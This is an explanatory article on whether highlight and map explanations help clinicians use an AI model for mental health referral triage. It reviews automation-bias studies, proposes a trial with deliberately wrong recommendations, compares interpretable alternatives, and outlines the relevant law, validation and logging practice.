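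A model's good record can make its later errors more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced readers. Clinicians could come to trust a triage model in the same way if it is right most of the time, and they would then be unlikely to challenge its occasional errors.

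*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, so accuracy could have risen in one group and fallen in the other.

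In these experiments, the recommendation had most of the effect, whether helpful or harmful, and the explanation changed little. But most of the experiments used images, lists of variables or short descriptions. No published trial seems to have tested how a patient map or highlighted notes affect triage decisions, with right and wrong advice analysed separately. Highlighted text could work better than a shaded X-ray because a clinician can read and judge a sentence within seconds. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) gives some support for this, as verifiable explanations helped readers check the evidence in chest X-rays. But a busy clinician might still read one darkly highlighted, relevant sentence and stop reading.

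### What patients said about triage software

Smith and colleagues ran their focus group as part of CHRONOSIG, the programme behind the Oxford triage model. The name is short for "chronological signature", a summary of a patient's history that the software learns to associate with triage decisions. Oxford Academic Health Partners' *Augmenting clinical decision making with Chronosig* describes CHRONOSIG as a tool that works alongside the clinician.

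The 16 participants met online for 90 minutes. They first discussed decision tools in general, including a calculator that GPs use to estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke. They then discussed a possible use of CHRONOSIG to identify people with hard-to-treat depression. Two researchers who had not previously been involved in CHRONOSIG coded the transcript.

The displays only partly address the concern of the participant who worried that "the clinician may not know how the tool has reached its conclusion". A clinician using the Oxford prototype could show a patient which passages the model had weighted most heavily, but couldn't say whether those passages led to the recommendation unless the builders had tested this.

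Other participants worried that the records were incomplete. One feared that patients' stories were "not all on record", and another said that different organisations held parts of their history and that the GP sometimes lacked it. Patients may therefore be better than clinicians at spotting what is missing. If a clinician showed them the highlighted notes, they could point out an outdated diagnosis or a missing important event.

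A few participants also feared that clinicians would rely on the tool and neglect face-to-face assessment. All participants agreed that clinicians should use it only as part of a consultation. They still named more benefits than harms, especially shorter waits and earlier access to specialist treatment. Some hoped the tool would reduce bias. That depends on the training data and is far from certain for a model that learns from past decisions.

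The group raised a useful list of concerns, but we can't tell from it how common they are. The participants who gave their age were between 35 and 71, so the group lacked the younger adults who make up much of an early psychosis team's caseload. Of the 15 participants who gave their ethnicity, 13 were White British.

### A trial of the map and the highlights

A trial could compare five versions of the screen:

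1. the record alone
2. the record and the recommendation
3. the record, the recommendation and the map
4. the record, the recommendation and the highlights
5. the record, the recommendation and both displays

Versions 2 to 5 should all show the same five team probabilities, so that they differ only in their displays. Each clinician would use every version but see each record only once. The researchers would rotate the records so that each one appears in all five versions across the group. Otherwise, one version might look better only because it had the easier patients.

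With enough clinicians, the researchers could add a version with random shading, similar to the uninformative sentence Jacobs and colleagues used. If random shading makes clinicians follow the recommendation as often as the real highlights do, the clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to what it shows.

Each clinician could read 20 fictional but realistic records: 15 of about the median length in the Oxford data (1,323 tokens) and five of about the average length (6,420 tokens). At 250 words a minute, this would take a little over two and a half hours, so it needs at least two sessions. The long records are essential because they are the ones on which the highlights are supposed to save time. Before anyone runs the model, a panel of clinicians from several teams should decide which team or teams would suit each patient, and they must be able to answer "none of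 the five".

**Planted errors.** The model should be wrong for five of each clinician's 20 records, one in each version of the screen. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* used the same proportion, with 18 right recommendations and six plausible wrong ones in random order, and the researchers didn't tell participants the ratio. A triage trial could use five kinds of error:

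| Planted error | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The recommendation depends on a clinic's name | The highlights |
| The model treats a denied symptom as present | The highlights, if the clinician reads the whole sentence |
| The patient fits two teams and the model picks the less suitable one | The map, if the nearby patients went to both teams |
| The patient suits none of the five teams | The record, and perhaps the map |
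| The decisive fact is in old notes beyond the length limit | Only the unshaded text |

The researchers should edit each record until the real model makes the error, then use the displays it produces. If they drew misleading displays by hand, they would be testing their own idea of what an error looks like. They should also try the cases on clinicians who won't take part in the trial. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) reports a pilot of this kind, in which clinicians showed 93 per cent agreement with the researchers' ratings of which recommendations were safe.

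Some of the correct recommendations should have poor highlights, such as an address in the darkest colour. A clinician who rejects these recommendations without looking for other evidence has learned to distrust poor highlights but may still send patients to the wrong team.

**Instructions.** Participants should get the same information about the model's accuracy and limits as they would in a real service. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), the researchers didn't tell physicians whether the AI had been tested, and thought most had probably assumed it was validated and free of errors.

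**Outcomes.** The main outcome is the share of records for which the clinician chooses a suitable team, with separate results for right and wrong recommendations. The researchers should also measure:

- the time taken to reach a decision, and how many of the panel's key passages the clinician can point to afterwards
- whether the clinician noticed an urgent risk in the unshaded text, such as a recent suicide attempt
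- how another clinician and a person with experience of mental health services judge the written reasons, without knowing which version of the screen the writer used
- how often clinicians choose the team that the model wrongly recommends, compared with how often they choose it from the record alone

The last comparison matters because clinicians may get difficult records wrong even without advice. If 15 per cent of clinicians choose the wrong team without any advice and 40 per cent choose it after the model recommends it, the recommendation accounts for about 25 of those 40 percentage points. The study should also report the judges' ratings of the reasons separately for right and wrong decisions. If the displays make reasons for wrong decisions more convincing, the next team will find it harder to object.

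The trial needs roughly 270 clinicians. This assumes that 60 per cent of clinicians choose a suitable team when shown a wrong recommendation on its own, and that the trial needs an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 48 per cent. A standard calculation for two independent groups then requires about 267 decisions in each, and each clinician makes one such decision per version of the screen. The true number could be higher or lower, because decisions by the same clinician or about the same record are not independent. The estimate of 270 is more than Jacobs and colleagues recruited but fewer than took part in the *JAMA* trial. Comparing the five kinds of error in detail would need many more clinicians.

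**A worked example.** Here are some invented results for three of the five versions:

| What clinicians saw | Suitable team, right advice | Suitable team, wrong advice | All records in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| Record and recommendation | 90% | 60% | 82.5% |
| Record, recommendation and both displays | 94% | 48% | 82.5% |

Nobody saw any advice in the first row, so the columns compare the same two sets of records. The second set is harder for both clinicians and the model.

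The displays raise accuracy by 4 points when the advice is right and lower it by 12 points when it is wrong. Three-quarters of the recommendations are right, so the gain (0.75 × 4 = 3 points) and the loss (0.25 × 12 = 3 points) cancel out, and overall accuracy is 82.5 per cent with or without the displays. The displays make clinicians more likely to follow the model whether it is right or wrong, but a reader who saw only the average would conclude that they had no effect.

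The displays' overall effect would be different in a service where the model made more or fewer errors. If they raise clinicians' accuracy by *G* points when the model's advice is right and lower it by *L* points when the advice is wrong, they improve overall accuracy only if the model's error rate is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). Here, that threshold is 4 / (4 + 12), or 25 per cent.

| What clinicians saw | If 10% of advice is wrong | If 30% of advice is wrong |
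|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 81.2% | 79.6% |
| Record and recommendation | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| Record, recommendation and both displays | 89.4% | 80.2% |

The displays are clearly worth having when 10 per cent of the model's recommendations are wrong, but when 30 per cent are wrong, clinicians do better with the recommendation alone. The higher rate is realistic for a service in which three in ten referrals belong with none of the five teams, even if the model is almost perfect for the rest.

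These calculations treat all errors as equally serious. If sending a patient to the wrong team usually causes a week's delay, the average may be a fair guide. If some of the wrong recommendations involve people at risk of suicide, a service could reasonably reject the displays even at the 10 per cent error rate, because they lower accuracy from 60 to 48 per cent for patients the model gets wrong.

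## Deciding whether a displayed black box is good enough to use

A service that has trial results for the displays still has to decide whether it needs a black box. Critics of explanations agree that clinicians shouldn't trust them too readily. Some want to replace the black box with a model that people can understand, while others would keep it and rely on tests of how well it works.

### The case for a readable model

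Many explanations of a black box come from a second, simpler model built to imitate it. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such an explanation can't be perfect, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the two models agree 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. Rudin therefore wants builders to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

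This objection applies only partly to the Oxford highlights, because attention weights are part of the model's own calculation. But another of Rudin's objections does apply. She shows two heatmaps of a dog photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. Researchers often publish only the heatmap for the correct label, so readers don't notice the problem. The Oxford prototype also shows just one set of highlights for each note. If the psychosis and perinatal highlights for a note look alike, they can't explain why the model chose one team over the other.

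Black boxes also make it hard to use information from outside the records. Suppose a black box gives the psychosis team a probability of 0.90, and a GP mentions on the phone that the patient has taken antipsychotics for eight years. The clinician can't tell how far to lower the probability because, unlike with a readable model, they can't see whether treatment history already counts towards it.

Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In one of her examples, three rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that has more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most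 1 per cent, and the researchers gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. As an explanation, Rudin suggests that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is probably interpretable.

Clinical notes are not structured data, so these examples are weak evidence about triage. But Taylor and colleagues compared their language models only with other language models, so we don't know how accurate a readable model would have been. Logistic regression on words and short phrases would be a natural comparison. It might do well, since a version of the Oxford model that used only the first 512 tokens of each record still reached 97.4 per cent accuracy. The regression's weights would also clearly show whether it relied on clinic names. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. The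 Oxford researchers could do this with the data they already have.

### The case for relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, have similar doubts but reach a different conclusion. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and they warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. They recommend thorough validation instead, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere.

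Other critics worry that explanations give users false confidence. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for users' mistaken belief that they understand the model better. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that after-the-fact explanations dominate clinical AI. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, from the same year, describes them as unstable and poorly validated.

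The philosopher Alex London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" if it reduces accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that accuracy helps patients only if clinicians respond well to the output. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians could have nearly doubled their scores by following every recommendation, but their scores barely improved. This supports the reply, but it doesn't show that clinicians would use a readable model better.

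The comparison with lithium has another weakness. Doctors accept lithium because they know what happens to patients who take it. The Oxford evaluation measured agreement with past decisions, and nobody has followed patients the model helped triage. London's argument would support the model only after a study of outcomes.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the choice between validating a model and explaining it, since a service can require both. They also argue that health records are easier to explain than images, because a doctor can judge whether a highlighted blood glucose value is a sensible reason for a prediction, whereas a highlighted pixel means nothing by itself. Shaded text is somewhere between images and health records, because a clinician can read the word "voices" but the model's numbers for it also reflect the surrounding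 text.

A service deciding whether to use a model should rely mainly on validation. The Oxford researchers tested their model only on patients from one trust. Because the trained model is private, another trust would have to train its own version, which would test the method but not the Oxford model.

Explanations are still useful for finding faults before a trial. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", printed on some images to show the type of machine. She concedes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. Builders can use highlights to find out whether a triage model relies on addresses or team names, even if clinicians never see the highlights.

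### The framework's advice on the final stage

Joyce and colleagues cite both Rudin's paper and the one by Ghassemi and colleagues, and say that their framework "lowers our ambitions" for explainability. Its presentation criterion requires only that users can explore how outputs vary with inputs. A display that allows this can be completely faithful to the model within its limits. If a clinician deletes a symptom and reruns the model, the new probability is the model's true response to that edit. The map and the highlights don't allow this kind of exploration, so they fall short of even the lower aim.

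The framework also includes advice for relying less on displays to explain a model. If builders need an opaque program to turn complex data into features, they should keep it separate and put a readable model on top. Joyce and colleagues consider the objection that this final model may need several layers to combine the features. They answer that a model with several layers is still opaque, may fit the training data too closely, and is unlikely to be useful for high-stakes decisions.

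The triage model, which came a year later and shares several authors, mostly doesn't follow this advice. If its final stage has only one layer, the calculation is simple enough to describe, since it adds up weighted numbers for each team. But the inputs are lists of 768 numbers without clinical names, so the weights mean nothing to a clinician. In their best model, the researchers also trained the encoder and the final stage together.

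One version came closer. It left the original language model unchanged and trained about 0.8 million added parameters instead of all 125 million, so other tools could share the same language model. Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.968, and the features still had no names.

To follow the advice fully, builders could have the opaque component estimate the probability of each of a list of clinical findings. A points system would then combine the estimates. Here is an invented example with two teams:

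| Finding | Estimated probability | Points, psychosis team | Points, older adults' team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears voices | 0.9 | 3 | 0 |
| Has abnormal beliefs | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Memory is getting worse | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| Is over 65 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

Multiplying each probability by the points gives the psychosis team 4.3 and the older adults' team 0.3. The usual conversion turns these scores into a probability of 0.98 for the psychosis team. If the clinician reads the note and finds that the patient denied hearing voices, they can correct the first estimate to 0 and see how much the mistake mattered. The psychosis team's score falls to 1.6 and its probability to 0.79.

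This design needs more work from experts than that of Taylor and colleagues, who deliberately avoided expert annotation. Clinicians have to choose the findings and check the estimates against a sample of notes. The list of findings may also omit something important.

Alternatively, Joyce and colleagues suggest using a complex model to find which features matter, then fitting a readable model to those features alone. For triage, builders could collect the phrases whose deletion changes the most recommendations, ask clinicians to remove the addresses and team names, and fit a logistic regression to the rest. They would need to test it on new patients, because they would have used the original data to choose the phrases.

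### Scoring a patient by similarity to a typical one

A prototype network scores a patient by their similarity to a learned typical case. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) describes one called ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from hospital admission notes. It starts like the triage model, with a separate attention-weighted summary **v** for each diagnosis. Training also produces a prototype **u** for each diagnosis, a list of numbers the same length as **v**. The score is 1/(1 + exp(*d*)), where *d* is the straight-line distance between **v** and **u**.

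A distance of 3 gives a score of 0.05, a distance of 1 gives 0.27, and a perfect match gives the maximum, 0.5. Because the score can't go higher, a display shouldn't present it as the probability of a diagnosis. For triage, though, this kind of score has an advantage over five probabilities that must add up to 1. If a patient is far from every team's prototype, all five scores are low, and the display can show that no team looks suitable.

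van Aken and colleagues tested the model on 48,745 notes from intensive care, with 1,266 possible diagnoses. Their main measure was the chance that a patient with a diagnosis scores higher than a patient without it, averaged over all diagnoses. ProtoPatient scored 86.9 per cent, against 83.5 for the best ordinary language model. It improved most on rare diagnoses.

The prototypes don't account for all of this gain. The comparison model had no separate attention weights for each diagnosis. When the researchers added these, it scored 84.1, slightly above the 83.6 for a version of ProtoPatient that also used 768 numbers per summary. ProtoPatient reached 86.9 only after they cut the summaries to 256 numbers. The Oxford model already has label-wise attention, so builders can't assume that prototypes would make it more accurate.

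Two doctors reviewed ProtoPatient's output for 20 patients. For the main diagnoses, they judged 21 of 23 prototypical patients to have typical signs, and found 17 of them helpful. They also rated the highlighted text for all 203 diagnoses they examined:

| Prediction | Highlights mostly relevant | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted a diagnosis | 78 of 88 | 89% |
| Wrongly predicted a diagnosis | 50 of 71 | 70% |
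| Missed a diagnosis | 22 of 44 | 50% |

The second row shows that most of the wrong predictions came with highlights that looked relevant. This matters for triage because a clinician who checked only the highlights would probably have accepted many of those predictions.

van Aken and colleagues also found that masking the highlighted words reduced performance faster than masking words chosen by four after-the-fact methods. But they applied those methods to a different model, so the models themselves may explain part of the difference.

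ProtoPatient is also only partly readable. The score depends on the distance to the prototype **u**, which is a list of numbers, but the display shows the training patient closest to **u**, who may differ from it in ways that affect the score. The encoder and the attention weights remain opaque. A team's display would also have to show a real patient's notes to staff who may have no right to read them.

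Each diagnosis also has only one prototype. An older adults' team treats both dementia and depression, and a single prototype for the team might lie between the two and resemble neither. Van Aken and colleagues propose several prototypes per diagnosis and suggest that doctors could add their own. A team could write fictional notes for each kind of patient it accepts, which would also solve the privacy problem.

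### Answering a guideline's questions

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, separate the reading of a note from the decision. Their system handles telephone triage, in which a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or only care at home. It works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the caller's age, sex and reason for calling from the nurse's note.
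2. The system narrows 314 guidelines to a shortlist, and the language model picks one.
3. The language model answers yes or no to every question in that guideline. One question is whether the patient has vomited blood, with an exception for a few red streaks on a single occasion.
4. A fixed rule goes through the answers from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation.

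In a test on 566 synthetic cases, the system chose the correct level of care 95 per cent of the time. The same language model (GPT-5.2) scored 47 per cent without a guideline, mostly because it recommended care that was too urgent. When the model was given the chosen guideline but picked the level of care itself, it scored 90 per cent. Access to the guideline therefore accounts for 43 of the 48 percentage points gained, and the separate questions and the rule account for the other 5.

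The questions are more useful than the small gain in accuracy suggests. A clinician can compare each answer with the note, correct a wrong one and apply the rule again by hand. The answers on the screen determine the recommendation, which nobody has shown for the Oxford highlights. But each answer is still a black-box judgement, and the rule doesn't show whether the model answered "yes" because of the patient's symptoms or because of a misleading word.

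The test also favoured the system, because the guideline's publisher wrote the cases, each to test one question. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy was only 41 and 58 per cent. Experts judged that these cases often lacked details that the guidelines require, but real referral letters often lack details too.

Missing information is a particular problem because the system treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. Suppose a guideline sends people with psychosis to the early psychosis team unless they have had six months of treatment. The record of the man who had heard voices for ten years didn't mention treatment, so the system would assume he had had none and recommend the team. A safer version would have a third answer, "not recorded", and prompt the clinician to call the GP. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can ask for missing information.

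A referral guideline could check for immediate danger first and send this man to a crisis team, which the Oxford model can't recommend. But somebody has to write it, and the teams have to agree on it. This may be difficult where teams apply their criteria inconsistently, although agreeing on a guideline could reduce bouncing even without software.

Fixed rules can also be too crude. NHS Providers' *Demystifying clinical AI in mental health* (2026) gives the example of a rule that sends everyone with a depression score above 15 to a specialist service, including people whose long-term condition is already under control. Clinicians need to be able to override the rule and record why.

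| Design | What determines the recommendation | What remains opaque | What builders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and highlights | A network's calculation on hidden summaries | Nearly everything | Past referrals |
| Named findings and points | The findings and points on the screen | How the program estimates each finding | A list of findings and checked examples |
| Prototype network | Distance to each prototype | The encoder, the weights and the prototype's numbers | Past referrals, and notes that staff may see |
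| Guideline questions | The first "yes" | How the model picks the guideline and answers | A guideline that the teams accept |

### What the law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient. Software that fails this condition is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device. Many of the AI devices that the FDA has cleared or approved contain black boxes, according to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*.

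A map and highlights probably wouldn't satisfy the condition by themselves. A clinician can review the patient's notes, but can't review the basis for the recommendation unless tests have shown that the highlighted text affects the recommendation. Answers to guideline questions fit the condition much better, if the clinician has time to check them.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, publishes the guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*. Taylor and colleagues cite it as a reason to let users question their model. The guidance describes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, what data the system used, how the organisation made it fair, how safe and accurate the system is, and how it may affect people. Highlights could help explain the reasons and the data. The service would have to cover the rest in writing,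 in language patients understand. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's rules on automated decisions, so services should check for updates to the guidance.

European data protection law gives people extra rights when a decision comes "solely" from automated processing. Rudin doubts that the law clearly requires explanations to be accurate or faithful. A triage decision should not count as solely automated if a clinician really makes it, but that argument would be weaker if the clinician approved every recommendation without reading it.

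The UK also regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. NHS Providers explains that manufacturers must manage risks, provide clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh them, and monitor the product in use. Manufacturers can self-declare that the lowest-risk products comply, but an approved body must assess the others. A convincing display can't replace these requirements. In March 2026, the medicines and devices regulator was still preparing a new framework for healthcare AI, due later that year.

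The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment and systems for triaging emergency patients. Referral triage is more likely to fall into the first group. Suppliers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and state their accuracy and limitations. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Highlights may help users interpret a recommendation, but a display that makes clinicians accept more wrong advice would undermine the oversight the Act requires.

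The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties for emergency triage and August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so suppliers should check the dates in the current text. A UK trust that uses its own tool only on its own patients would not normally fall under the Act.

### Choosing a design

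A service can work through these questions in order:

1. **Can the teams agree on written criteria?** If they can, builders should first try a system that answers questions about those criteria. It can include crisis teams, general CMHTs and "none of these", and clinicians can check its answers.
2. **Does a readable model do about as well as the black box?** Builders should compare both on the same referrals, with separate results for each team. If the difference is small, the service should use the readable model.
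3. **Does the black box work on recent referrals, and at other trusts?** The test should include patients who suit none of the teams, and clinicians should judge the right answers independently. A model that fails shouldn't go into service, however good its displays look.
4. **Do clinicians make better decisions with the recommendation than without it?** If they don't, the service should leave it out. A search tool for the notes may still save time.
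5. **Do the displays improve decisions further?** The service should show the highlights only if they pass the deletion tests and a trial finds no unacceptable increase in accepted errors. The map has to pass its own checks.

If the black box passes the first four questions but its displays fail the fifth, clinicians should see only the recommendation, the probabilities and a short statement of the validation results. That statement should cover patients like the one they are triaging, such as "For perinatal referrals with short records, this model was right 78 times out of 100." Builders can still use the map and highlights to find faults.

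Answering the second question takes some arithmetic. Suppose that, out of 1,000 referrals, only the black box is right on 40 and only the readable model is right on 25, a lead of 15 for the black box. If the two models were equally good, each of these 65 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the lead would have a standard deviation of √65, or about 8. A lead of at least 15 for either model would then occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The black box may be slightly better, but the evidence is weak, and most services should prefer the model they can read.

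If the black box's advantage were larger, say 60 more referrals triaged correctly in every 1,000, and a test at another trust found a similar gain, a service would need a good reason to reject it. The severity of the errors also matters, because 15 extra mistakes that delay urgent care could do more harm than 60 that add a day's paperwork.

### What to log and recheck

*Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as the ability to trace every decision to a specific version of a model. For triage, the log should be detailed enough to reconstruct what the clinician saw:

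- the versions of the model, the display software and any guideline
- which notes the model processed, and where the length limit cut them off
- all five probabilities, and the highlights and map as they appeared on the screen
- the clinician's provisional choice, final decision and reason for any disagreement
- which team accepted the patient, how long this took and whether the patient reached a crisis service first

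Staff should review this log regularly, by team and by patient group. They should look closely at cases where the clinician rejected the recommendation or the receiving team sent the patient on. In the UK, they can also report safety concerns about medical devices through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

After any update, builders should run the old and new versions on the same set of referrals, because overall accuracy can hide important changes. Suppose both versions are right on 950 of 1,000 referrals, but the new one corrects 30 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones. If 20 of the new mistakes and none of the corrected ones involve perinatal patients, the service has become worse for the perinatal team even though overall accuracy hasn't changed.

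Retraining also changes the embeddings and the attention weights, so builders have to redraw the map, recalculate the distances that flag unfamiliar patients, recalibrate the probabilities and repeat the deletion tests. If the highlights cover different text or influence clinicians differently, the old trial results may no longer apply.

Some changes can come from outside, such as when a team revises its criteria, a clinic moves, the trust introduces a new template for notes, or a supplier withdraws a language model. Janiszewski and colleagues had to rerun two earlier systems on GPT-5.2 to compare them with their own, because the original models were no longer available. A service that depends on a supplier's model needs advance notice of withdrawal and enough time to repeat its tests.

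The model can distort the data used to train later versions. If clinicians follow its recommendations, the teams it favours will accept more patients, and a new version will be trained on these decisions as if clinicians had made them independently. Measured accuracy could then rise while triage stayed the same or got worse. To guard against this, the service can have clinicians triage a small random sample of referrals without seeing the recommendation, and use that sample to check each new version.
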